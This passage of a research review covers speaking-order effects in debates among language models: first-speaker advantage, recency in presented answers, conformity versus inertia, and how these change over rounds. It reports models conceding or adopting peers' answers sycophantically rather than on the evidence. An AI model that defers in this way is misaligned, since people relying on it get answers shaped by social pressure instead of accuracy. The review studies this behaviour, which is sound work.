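| MMLU-Pro | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |

In all 40 combinations of trio and benchmark, the strong model had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher in 30 of them and lower in eight. The significance tests assume the 40 results are independent, but they aren't, because all the trios answered the same questions and only two models served as the strong model. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain the shift in influence, since it went the same way in all 40.

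Order mattered least in algebra, where a model can check an argument by redoing the calculation, and most on SuperGPQA, where the groups made the most mistakes. Model judges similarly rely more on position when the evidence is less conclusive.

### Why accuracy moved so little

Alone, the strong models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weaker ones 41.3%, a gap of 21 points. The whole gap comes from questions on which they disagree, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. Choosing the strong model's answer instead of the weaker model's in every disagreement would therefore raise accuracy by 21 points. Letting the strong model speak first gets its answer chosen in only an extra 21% of disagreements. If those were typical, accuracy would rise by 21% of 21 points, or about 4.4 points. Many of these switches don't change accuracy because both answers are wrong, and some lower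 it because the weaker model was right.

The actual gain was 2.3 points, about half of that. When the outcome depends on speaking order, the strong model's answer is apparently less of an improvement than usual. This is plausibly because a strong model with a good argument for a correct answer tends to win in either order, so order mostly matters on questions it was unsure about. The machine-key trio's results on GPQA Diamond are an extreme case. Moving the strong model from last to first raised its influence from 25% to 66%, but the group's accuracy fell from 53% to 52%.

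### Does a bigger lead protect the strong model?

Xu and colleagues found that speaking order affects influence less as the strong model's lead in solo accuracy grows. For each extra point of lead, the difference in influence between speaking first and speaking last falls by 0.39 points. The effect of order on accuracy did not change significantly with the lead.

Averaging their published results separately for the two strong models gives:

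| Strong model | Accuracy alone | Group accuracy, strong model first / last | Influence, strong model first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 63.5% / 61.6% | 73% / 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 74.1% / 71.2% | 87% / 69% |

Speaking order changed the older model's influence by 25 percentage points and the newer model's by 17, but speaking first multiplied the odds of prevailing by about 2.9 for both. The newer model may be just as sensitive to order, with fewer points to gain because it already wins most disagreements.

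On average, the groups were more accurate than the strong model alone, even when it spoke last. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaker models contribute something useful. But the gain depended on the strong model. Groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better than it did alone, whether it spoke first or last. Groups with Gemini 3 Flash did two points better than it did alone when it spoke first, and slightly worse when it spoke last.

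Even the gains may have little to do with the other models, because a model working alone answered once, while a model in a group could reconsider its answer three times. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by giving some models the same number of turns without showing them one another's answers. Xu and colleagues had no such control. Its absence matters little for comparing the two speaking orders, since every model had four turns in both, but it matters for the claim that the weaker models helped.

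### Making the strong model harder to persuade

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues tried giving models personalities based on two of the "Big Five" traits from psychology, agreeableness and extraversion. They kept the strong model last in the speaking order. They prompted low-agreeableness models to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", and high-agreeableness models to accommodate the others and move towards compromise.

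| Who received the prompt | Change in strong model's influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong model, more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weaker models, more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weaker models, less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |

With the less agreeable prompt, the strong model in the trio answering the machine-key question kept its answer, the shaft's diameter, and objected that the thickness follows from the diameter. Both copies of the weaker model switched to that answer in the second round, and the group got the question right.

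Giving the strong model more influence did not always improve accuracy. Making the weaker models agreeable raised the strong model's influence but did not change accuracy. Pairing a stubborn strong model with two agreeable partners gave it the most influence (71.4%, against 68.4% when only the strong model had a prompt), but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. A weaker model that gives in too easily can't correct the strong model's mistakes.

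The less agreeable prompt gave both strong models more influence, but it raised group accuracy more with Gemini 3 Flash, which was usually right when it disagreed with its partners. Gemini 3 Flash's influence rose by ten points and its groups' accuracy by three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's influence rose by nine points and its groups' accuracy by only 0.3. According to the literature review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied 23 models and found that methods for making a model resist incorrect peers generally also made it less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on GPQA, one of the four benchmarks here.

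Personality also probably explains little of the effect, since the prompt directly tells the model not to change its answer. In a robustness check on one trio, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers named only the trait and left out the instructions. The label "low agreeableness" alone raised the strong model's influence by about two points over no prompt, compared with five points for the full prompt. Accuracy with the label alone was 74.2%, compared with 74.4% without a prompt. One trio is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the instruction to resist matters more than the trait.

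Extraversion had no consistent effect on influence. Prompts for high and low extraversion both reduced the influence of the side that received them by three to four points. This may mean that a personality prompt has some effect whatever trait it describes. A prompt with every trait set to neutral would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

Letting the strong model speak first did more than any of these prompts, with 79.8% influence and 68.8% accuracy. Both remedies require knowing which model is stronger, so the prompt is mainly useful when something else determines the speaking order.

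Someone who knows the models' track records could also share them with the models. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, a model read an answer that disagreed with its own, from a peer described as having either a strong or a poor track record. The strong record shifted all three models tested towards the peer's answer, and by more than calling the peer a professor did. Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts have this kind of information about one another. Batra and colleagues did not vary who spoke first, so their experiments don't show whether this information would reduce the order effect.

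### Speaking first, or being outnumbered

Xu and colleagues call their result "first-speaker bias", but a strong model that speaks last has more than one disadvantage. It has seen another answer before giving its own, and has seen that answer twice, from two copies of the same model. Both copies have also committed to an answer before seeing the strong model's. The experiment can't separate the effects of these disadvantages because it tested only two orders, strong-weak-weak and weak-weak-strong.

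The term "first-speaker bias" implies that later models anchor on the first answer. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes groups of large models that agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. It attributes this to later models passing on the first one's decision unchanged, but agreement alone doesn't prove that, since similar models often reach the same decision separately.

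Majority pressure can also exist without a speaking order. In Batra and colleagues' main debates, three copies of one model answered independently, then read one another's answers and revised simultaneously. Among groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83%, depending on the model, settled on the initial majority's answer. Following the majority is partly sensible, since an answer two copies give is more likely to be right than an answer only one gives. But the initial majority was also the most common source of unanimous wrong answers.

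Repetition may add to the pressure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) cites findings that models revise their answers more often as the majority against them grows, and that repeating a claim can outweigh the credibility of its source. Two copies of one model could easily produce this effect, because the second largely repeats the first.

Once the strong model has given in, the group is unlikely to recover. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams of models solve puzzles about who is lying. When a model shared a wrong majority answer before a round of debate, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the teams. These are the two models in the machine-key trio, which was in the same position after its first three turns. (Wu and colleagues also found that "debate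 order" had no significant effect, but they meant the order in which a team discussed the characters in the puzzle, so this says nothing about speaking order.)

A model's commitment to its own earlier answer could matter as much as the number of models that hold each answer. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on a model's previous answer and a disagreeing peer's answer, without changing the wording of either. The model shifted towards whichever text was labelled as its own latest opinion. This changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of about two in one model and nearly four in another. In the weak-weak-strong order, both weaker copies have already given their own answers when they hear the strong model, whereas in the strong-weak-weak order they hear it before they answer.

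It would be informative to put the strong model in the middle, where it would see one opposing answer before giving its own, and the second weaker copy would see both sides before committing to an answer. If the group anchors on the first answer, the strong model's influence should stay near 59%, because a weaker copy still opens. If its influence rises well above that, majority pressure or commitment accounts for much of the order effect. Xu and colleagues kept the weaker copies next to each other to hold the interaction between them constant. The 21-point difference is therefore a clean estimate of the effect of moving one model from in front of two that agree to behind them, which is a narrower finding than a general advantage for first speakers.

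### When the correct answers come last

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Their groups did better when the correct answers came at the end.

Ten copies of one model first answered a question independently. Each copy then read a list of the others' answers and gave an updated answer, and the group voted. In the "Truth Last" condition, the researchers used the answer key to put the correct answers at the end of the list. The tasks included logical deduction and identifying geometric shapes from text. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine models, in the usual fixed order and with the correct answers last.

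| Model | Logic: usual order / correct last | Shapes: usual order / correct last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.2% / 64.0% | 25.2% / 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4% / 81.8% | 64.8% / 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 76.0% / 89.6% | 65.2% / 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% / 90.4% | 72.2% / 76.0% |
| Qwen-plus | 94.0% / 94.0% | 65.2% / 69.6% |

(One sentence in the paper credits "Truth First" with the better results, but this looks like a slip, since the rest of the paper supports "Truth Last".)

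The small models gained the most. Qwen-plus may have gained nothing in logic because its score was already close to the maximum, but that doesn't explain why it and GPT-4o-mini gained only about four points on shapes, where both had plenty of room to improve.

This arrangement requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so Zhang and colleagues tested a substitute that puts the answer with the most support last. It raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy in logic from 41.2% to 50.0%, but a majority vote among independent answers, with no debate, reached 54.0%. The substitute beat majority voting in many other cases. However, when the most popular answer is wrong, the substitute puts that answer in the most influential place.

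A separate test shows that being placed last also helps wrong answers. The researchers chose three logic puzzles and collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each. They showed Qwen2.5 7B all 80 answers to a puzzle in different orders, 50 times per order. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct answer.

| Puzzle | Correct answers first, wrong ones last | Wrong answers first, correct ones last | Alternating, ending with a wrong one |
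|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of seven vehicles | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of seven fruits | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Positions of seven books | 2% | 78% | 14% |

In each row, the model had the same number of answers on either side, and which side came last nearly always decided the result. Ten wrong answers after 40 correct ones lowered accuracy to about 50% on the first two puzzles and 20% on the third. So correct answers being more convincing can't be the only reason "Truth Last" works, though three puzzles are too few to show how common such reversals are.

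### Arranging answers and changing them

The two studies varied different things. Zhang and colleagues varied presentation order. Every copy in their groups wrote its first answer before the researchers chose an order, so a correct answer stayed in the list wherever they put it, and the order affected only how much weight a reader gave it. The result resembles Labruna and colleagues' finding that model readers prefer the second of two arguments.

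In Xu and colleagues' groups, speaking order determined which answers the models gave. If the three models in the machine-key example had answered independently, their answers would have included "diameter", and listing it last might have improved its chances of being chosen. When the strong model spoke last, all three answered "thickness", so reordering their answers could not recover "diameter".

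So the results are compatible. A strong model that speaks last could benefit from recency in the next round, because its message is the latest one the first weaker copy reads. But if it has already adopted the weaker copies' answer, speaking last only reinforces that answer. Xu's 21 points are net of any such benefit.

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of presentation order in group debates. Two models debated either in ordinary language or by exchanging numerical representations instead of words. Each model normally read the other's previous response before its own, and the researchers also tried the reverse. Reversing the order made almost no difference when the two models ran at similar temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), but it could change accuracy considerably when the temperatures were far apart.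 One likely reason is that similar debaters write similar responses, so swapping them changes little.

A newer version of this test found almost no effect of position. When Batra and colleagues moved a model's own previous answer from after its peers' answers to before them, the average shift was about one-fortieth of the shift from exchanging the labels. That result is hard to reconcile with the reversals in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. The length of the list can't fully explain the difference, because on two of the three puzzles, placing one wrong answer after one correct answer was enough to cut accuracy to 6% or less. The studies used different models and prompts, and Zhang's three puzzles may be unusually sensitive to order. Labels may also matter, because a model that knows which answer is its own can use more than position to decide.

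## Models that try to persuade each other without a judge

When two models argue until one of them gives in, the model that starts usually wins. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Alison Moldovan-Mauer and Benedikt Mangold ran up to 1,000 one-on-one debates per condition with each of three models. Starters won 58% to 69% of the time, whether they argued for or against the proposition. Pressure from being outnumbered may have played a part in the trios of Xu and colleagues, but it can't explain this result because each debate had only two debaters.

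### A debate that ends with a concession

The debates covered 64 contested topics, such as whether museums should be free and whether the voting age should fall to 16. Two copies of one model took opposite sides. Each received a one-sentence persona, a claim to defend, and a "persuadability" of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, had designed the procedure to measure how much rudeness prolongs an argument:

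1. Each debater makes an opening statement.
2. The program picks a debater at random, who reads the whole exchange and either gives a new argument or replies with the single word "convinced".
3. The other debater has the same choice.
4. If neither concedes, a moderator (another model) checks whether the two now agree. If they don't, the program returns to step 2.

Polite debates lasted about eight or nine arguments on average.

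| Model | Starter wins when arguing for | Starter wins when arguing against | Gain in a side's win rate from starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 68% | 36 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 66% | 33 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 62% | 20 points |

The last column compares how often the same side wins when it speaks first and when its opponent does. The program assigned the sides, which avoids the main problem with the sequential debates run by Carro and colleagues, where the first speaker chose its own stance.

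Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold reused the personas from the earlier study when they added GPT-OSS and Mistral. One persona may well be more persuasive than its rival, but this can't explain why each side did better when it spoke first. The fixed personas and fixed persuadability limit how widely the result applies. Debaters instructed to be more stubborn might show a different effect.

More importantly, neither paper explains how the researchers decided who had won when the moderator ended a debate and nobody had conceded. The moderator reports only whether the debaters agree, with a short reason, and does not name a winner. It is also unclear whether the starter is the debater who makes the first opening statement or the one the program picks in step 2. If it is the one picked in step 2, both debaters have already read each other's opening statement, so the advantage can't come simply from making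 the first claim.

In two thirds of the Llama debates and three quarters of the others, one side also had instructions to be "toxic", which ranged from sarcasm to open insults. Toxic debaters won 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and side. The paper concludes that starters have an advantage regardless of toxicity, but gives starters' win rates only for all conditions combined.

The program chose the toxic debater at random, so toxicity shouldn't favour starters, but it can reduce their advantage by deciding debates that speaking order would otherwise have decided. If starting and toxicity each multiplied a debater's odds of winning by a fixed factor, Mistral starters would win about 63% of polite debates, compared with 60% overall, while the figure for Llama would barely change. Toxicity would therefore account for only a small part of the difference between the two models.

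### Why the second speaker gives in

In these debates the opponent is the only audience, so a closing speech that comes too late for the opponent to read cannot persuade anyone. When a debate ends with "convinced", the loser says it and so speaks last. The second debaters in Carro's experiment could not concede and had to persuade a judge, and an unanswered closing speech can win over a judge. Their success therefore doesn't contradict the success of starters here.

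Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold attribute the starter's advantage to anchoring on the first argument and to sycophancy, which they trace to training on human feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings makes a model more likely to agree. A debater receives its opponent's argument in a prompt, much as it would receive a user's opinion, and may agree with it for the same reason.

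Agreeableness explains why debates end, but two copies of one model should be equally agreeable. Something has to make the second speaker yield more often. The stopping rule can do this by itself if the debaters strictly alternate, because the second speaker has the first chance to concede. Let c be the chance that a debater concedes on any turn after the opening speech, and P the first speaker's chance of winning. The second speaker concedes at once with probability c. Otherwise the roles reverse, and the first speaker is now the one who may concede:

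$$P = c + (1-c)(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1}{2-c}$$

The first speaker wins 53% of the time if debaters concede on one turn in eight, and 77% if they concede on seven turns in ten. Very agreeable models can therefore produce a large first-speaker advantage without any anchoring. This effect can't explain much in *Beyond Inefficiency*, where debates averaged eight or nine arguments, which implies a concession rate of around one turn in eight. Choosing the next speaker at random would weaken or remove even that small advantage.

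A better explanation may be that the first speaker has already committed to an answer before it sees the opposing view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested the effect of commitment by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it another model's answer and that model's accuracy, and let it answer again. They let Gemma see its own first answer in half the conditions and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half.

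When the other model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39% of the time if it could. Seeing the answer no longer made a difference when the researchers attributed it to a different model. This fits the effect of swapping labels in Batra and colleagues' experiments.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose the model is 70% confident and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 61%. When its first answer was hidden, the model adjusted its confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 46%, and it would switch answers.

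A second speaker with no stated position is in much the same situation as the model with the hidden answer. The comparison fits Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debaters less well, because each had a claim to defend from the start. Early influence may also fade. In the political debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), speaking order shifted the models' attitudes mainly in the opening rounds.

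Some concessions have little to do with the opponent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. When the copies did see the others' answers, 47% changed. Of the answers that stayed the same when the copies reconsidered alone, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the copies could see them. A debater that says "convinced" might therefore have changed its mind anyway. This instability affects both debaters, so it can favour the first speaker only if the second speaker has more or earlier chances to concede.

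Deference can also occur when nobody speaks first. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied pairs of models that answered separately before debating. When one of the two began with the correct answer, the pair failed to agree on it in 55% to 86% of cases, depending on the models and the questions. With a judge deciding, the failure rate was 36% to 46%. The gap exaggerates the benefit of a judge, because a pair that still disagreed at the end counted as a failure, whereas a judge had to choose. (A judge tossing a coin between the two initial answers would fail 50% of the time.)

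### The same pair in both orders

The debaters in *Beyond Inefficiency* were always copies of one model, so its results can't show whether some models defer more than others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen paired OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with one another, and had the models in each pair respond simultaneously in some debates and take turns in others, using both speaking orders.

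The models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the posts that most divided commenters. Each model had to blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. A debate ended when the verdicts matched, or after four rounds. The researchers told the models to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to switch to an incorrect one "just for the sake of consensus".

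The first round of a simultaneous debate shows how often the two would agree anyway:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Agreed in round one, simultaneous | Agreed in round one, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT | 66% | Nearly 90% |
| GPT | Claude | 66% | 40% |
| Claude | Gemini | 53% | About 90% |
| GPT | Gemini | 54% | About 90% |

Reading the first speaker's verdict raised agreement when GPT or Gemini spoke second. When Claude spoke second after GPT, agreement was 26 points lower than when neither had read the other's verdict. The models therefore did not all defer equally to the first speaker, since that would have raised agreement in every row. Average agreement over the two Claude–GPT orders was about 65%, almost the same as without any influence, so pooling them would have hidden the order effect.

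When Claude opened, the two models agreed often, but they would have agreed on many of those dilemmas anyway. When neither saw the other's verdict, they disagreed on about 34% of dilemmas. When GPT spoke second, they disagreed on about 10%, so GPT apparently gave up its own verdict in roughly seven out of ten cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Each time, the debate ended on Claude's verdict before Claude had to answer any objection.

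GPT behaved differently when the models wrote simultaneously. It changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while its opponents changed theirs in 28% and 41%. The final verdicts in these debates therefore mostly resembled GPT's. In a test that used only the simultaneous format, GPT would have appeared to be the most stubborn of the three.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain both results with a statistical model that separates inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own verdict, from conformity, the tendency to give a verdict that others have given. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

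$$\text{score}(v) = \text{baseline} + \alpha \cdot \text{own} + \gamma_{\text{prev}} \cdot n_{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within}} \cdot n_{\text{within}}$$

The baseline reflects the model's general preferences and the particular dilemma. "Own" is 1 if v was the model's verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The two counts are how often v has come up in previous rounds and how often other models have already given it in the current round. Adding an amount x to a verdict's score multiplies its odds by $e^x$. The fitted multipliers are:

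| Model | Its own last verdict | Each appearance in previous rounds | Each appearance earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of blaming both parties, or odds of 1 to 4. If it speaks second, after an opponent who has blamed both, the chance rises to 70% for GPT (odds of 9.2 to 4) and 57% for Gemini, but stays at about 20% for Claude. In a simultaneous debate, GPT commits to a verdict before it reads the opponent's. The odds that GPT then gives its own earlier verdict are multiplied by 8.3, while one earlier appearance of the opponent's verdict multiplies the odds of that verdict by only 1.3.

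So GPT can show both inertia and conformity, depending on whether it has stated a verdict before reading another model's. The two traits don't always occur together. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed about as much inertia as GPT in simultaneous debates, but when another model had already given a verdict in the same round, DeepSeek's odds of giving the same verdict were about half what they would otherwise have been.

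The formula doesn't fully account for Claude. A multiplier of 1.0 implies that reading GPT's verdict doesn't change Claude's, yet the two agreed far less often when Claude replied to GPT. The multiplier was fitted across all of Claude's opponents, so it could hide a tendency to disagree with GPT in particular. The instructions also differed between the formats, which can affect verdicts. Gemini cleared the writer and blamed the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged alone, but in more than half when it had instructions for a simultaneous debate and had not yet read anything from its opponent. Comparing the two sequential orders avoids most of this problem, since their instructions differ only in who goes first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, which leaves individual verdicts uncertain but is unlikely to explain a 50-point difference over 1,000 dilemmas.

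Speaking order also affected who got the blame. When GPT spoke first and Claude last in debates among all three models, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the writer cleared and the other party blamed. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Mixing models may weaken the advantage of going first. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where groups of models make laws together, the first proposer's rule won in 25% of runs when the models were all copies of one model and in 12% when they were different. If all ten models took part in each mixed run, each would win 10% of the time if order made no difference, so going first may have given almost no advantage.

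Newer models may also be less sensitive to order. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model a view it had not favoured and attributed that view to the model itself, the user or another AI. The older GPT-4o came to prefer the view 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the rates for views attributed to itself and to another AI differed by only five percentage points. If commitment to an earlier answer produces much of GPT-4.1's order effect, the effect should be smaller in GPT-5.4, though Wang and Koch did not vary speaking order.

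They also found that when an argument supported a position one or two steps from a model's own, the model typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap, compared with 7% to 24% when the position was four or more steps away. A first speaker should therefore have more influence when the second speaker already holds a similar view. The Reddit dilemmas allowed small moves, such as from blaming both parties to blaming only one, but a debater in *Beyond Inefficiency* could only keep its position or give it up entirely.

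## How the order effect changes with the number of rounds

No published experiment seems to have run the same debates at several lengths and in both speaking orders, so nobody has directly measured whether extra rounds shrink the order effect. Some studies track an order effect, or something close to one, from round to round, and others compare debates of different lengths without reversing the speaking order. Together they suggest that the effect fades while the debaters keep disagreeing but lasts when one gives in early.

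### Fading and shrinking

An order effect may fade as a debate proceeds. It may also be smaller at the end of longer debates than at the end of shorter ones, which is a separate claim. Suppose someone runs a debate in both orders and asks the judge for an opinion after every round. Let E(t, T) be the gap between the judge's opinions in the two orders after round t of a debate that lasts T rounds. The effect fades within a ten-round debate if E(t, 10) falls as t rises. Longer debates end with a smaller effect if, for example, E(10, 10) is smaller than E(2, 2).

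E(2, 10) and E(2, 2) can differ because debaters who know when the debate ends may use the second round differently. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a debater who is certain the opponent can't react can get away with much bolder claims. Halfway through a long debate, the same claim would draw a reply. Adding rounds doesn't always shrink the gap between the orders. In the XOR example, the gap grows slightly before it vanishes.

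If debaters don't know how many rounds a debate will have, its early rounds can stand in for a shorter debate. In the group debates run by Xu and colleagues, the prompt for updating an answer never mentions how many rounds remain, so a vote after round two of a four-round debate is the vote a two-round debate would have produced. The researchers recorded every model's answer in every round but reported influence only for the final vote. Calculating influence for the earlier rounds too would give the order effect at four lengths without any new debates.

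### Political debates in all six orders

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* gives the clearest case of the order effect fading. Three copies of Llama 3.2 played a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. They made opening statements, took turns for ten rounds, and then made closing statements. The partisans were told to influence the neutral speaker, who was told to listen to both. Another model, Mistral 7B, read each statement and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly its speaker would agree with a claim about the topic, rather than picking a winner.

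The researchers tested all six speaking orders. Order had a significant effect on the average ratings in debates about abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). They report no such effect for their fourth topic, illegal immigration. All three speakers leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did, mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had opened.

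Part of the early difference is expected, because a Republican debater that speaks first hasn't read the Democrat's statement yet, so its opening should sound more Republican than a reply would. This doesn't explain why the neutral speaker also shifted, so the first speaker probably had some influence.

It is less clear that the replies reduced this influence. In the study's other debates, the Republican speakers moved towards the Democrats' positions while the other two speakers mostly kept theirs, and this happened with several models. If the models return to a default position, debates that start apart will end close together whatever the speakers argue.

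The request for a closing statement also changed attitudes. In a separate test, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary round and calculated a "reversion ratio" for each speaker:

$$R = \frac{\text{middle average} - \text{final rating}}{\text{middle average} - \text{opening rating}}$$

A value of 1 means the speaker ended where it began, 0 means it stayed at its mid-debate average, and a negative value means it moved further from its opening position. Republicans averaged −2.18 with an announced closing statement and −0.03 without one. For a Republican who opened at 6 and averaged 5.5 in the middle rounds, these values imply final ratings of about 4.4 with the announcement and 5.5 without it. A shift of that size could hide any order effect remaining after round ten, so the ratings from round ten would be a better test of whether the effect fades.

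### When early agreement preserves the effect

The models in those debates were assigned partisan identities, which gave them a reason to keep disagreeing. A voting group may soon have no one left to argue against the first speaker's answer.

Xu and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions to decide how long their debates should be. In both speaking orders, the share of questions on which all three models agreed rose sharply in the first few rounds and had largely levelled off by the fourth. Accuracy rose in a similar way, mostly between rounds one and four. These results don't show whether the order effect was growing or shrinking. But once three models agree, the majority answer can change only if at least two of them abandon it, so an order effect still present in round four would probably last to round eight.

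*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how fast a group can reach that point. Seven models from different providers first judged independently whether computer programs were correct. They then saw one another's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning in each of three further rounds.

| Stage | Unanimous verdicts | Individual verdicts changed since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
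| Independent answers | 39.5% | |
| After one round | 95.2% | 11.8% |
| After two rounds | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the first round, and by the third round every wrong group verdict was unanimous. These figures cover only the 291 of the 600 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict at every stage, and those programs tended to be the easier ones.

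The models had less influence on one another than the table suggests. When they reconsidered without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as when they saw them, so models may settle on similar answers just from being asked twice. But when Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the resulting changes went towards the random majority. The real debates can't show an effect of speaking order, because the models wrote simultaneously and read the other verdicts in random order. They do suggest that most of an opener's opportunity to influence a group comes in the first exchange.

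A model can also switch before it has argued anything. Batra and colleagues had models read their peers' answers, then made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen 3.5 9B went on to change its answer, it already had the new answer at this point in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52% against 35%). In a set of twelve-round debates, groups that had reached agreement tended to keep it. Some debates end too early for the order effect to fade. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's moral debates, nearly 90% ended in round one with one speaking order and 40% with the other.

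*Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) comes closest to testing how speaking order and the number of rounds interact. ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, Davinci-003, debated commonsense questions on which they disagreed. The researchers ran the debates in both orders and measured how much disagreement remained after each round. The models converged faster when Davinci-003, the weaker one, spoke first, but accuracy was slightly lower in that order, by 0.2 points on one dataset and by one or two points on the other (the paper gives two figures for the original order). This would fit an early error that nobody corrected. However, the round-by-round measure counts disagreements and doesn't show which model changed its answer, and the researchers didn't compare debates of different set lengths.

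The effect of presentation order also jumped early in the judge-and-critic panels that Ma and colleagues tested. When the critic was a copy of the judge, consistency fell from 77% to 70% in the first round and was still 70% after the third.

### Debates of different lengths

For the human debates on debate.org, we have win shares at three lengths, but only by side (Pro or Con). Liu and colleagues report that Con won most debates at every length and also spoke last in about 78% of them, so we can't tell from Con's win share whether voters were rewarding the side or the last word.

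Suppose for a moment that the side made no difference and the closing debater won with probability p, whichever side it was on. If Con closes a share c of the debates,

$$\text{Con's share of wins} = cp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for p gives the last column of the table.

| Rounds | Con's share of wins | Con spoke last | Implied win rate of the closing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.1% | 77.8% | 74% |
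| 4 | 55.1% | 78.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 62.1% | 78.1% | 72% |

The order effect shows no steady trend as the number of rounds increases. Each length has at least 500 debates, so the dip at four rounds is probably more than chance. But it may have nothing to do with length, because lengths were not randomly assigned and the topics and debaters may differ. Three-round debates also drew about ten votes on average, compared with seven for longer ones. Con may also have an advantage unrelated to speaking order, since attacking a proposition can be easier than defending it.

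Liu and colleagues tested model judges on a balanced sample of 500 three-round, 500 four-round and 300 five-round debates, but they pooled the lengths when they measured the preference for the closing side. Splitting the verdicts by length would show whether the preference grows as transcripts get longer, although better closing arguments in longer debates could produce the same pattern.

Kenton and colleagues cut the number of turns per debater in debates between models from three to one and found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Their debaters wrote simultaneously by default, so the one-turn debates contained no replies. In a separate test, they compared sequential and simultaneous debates and again found no significant effect on accuracy, but they never varied the number of turns and the debate format together. Because an order effect can exist without changing accuracy,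 these two null results don't show that the order effect is the same after one turn as after three.

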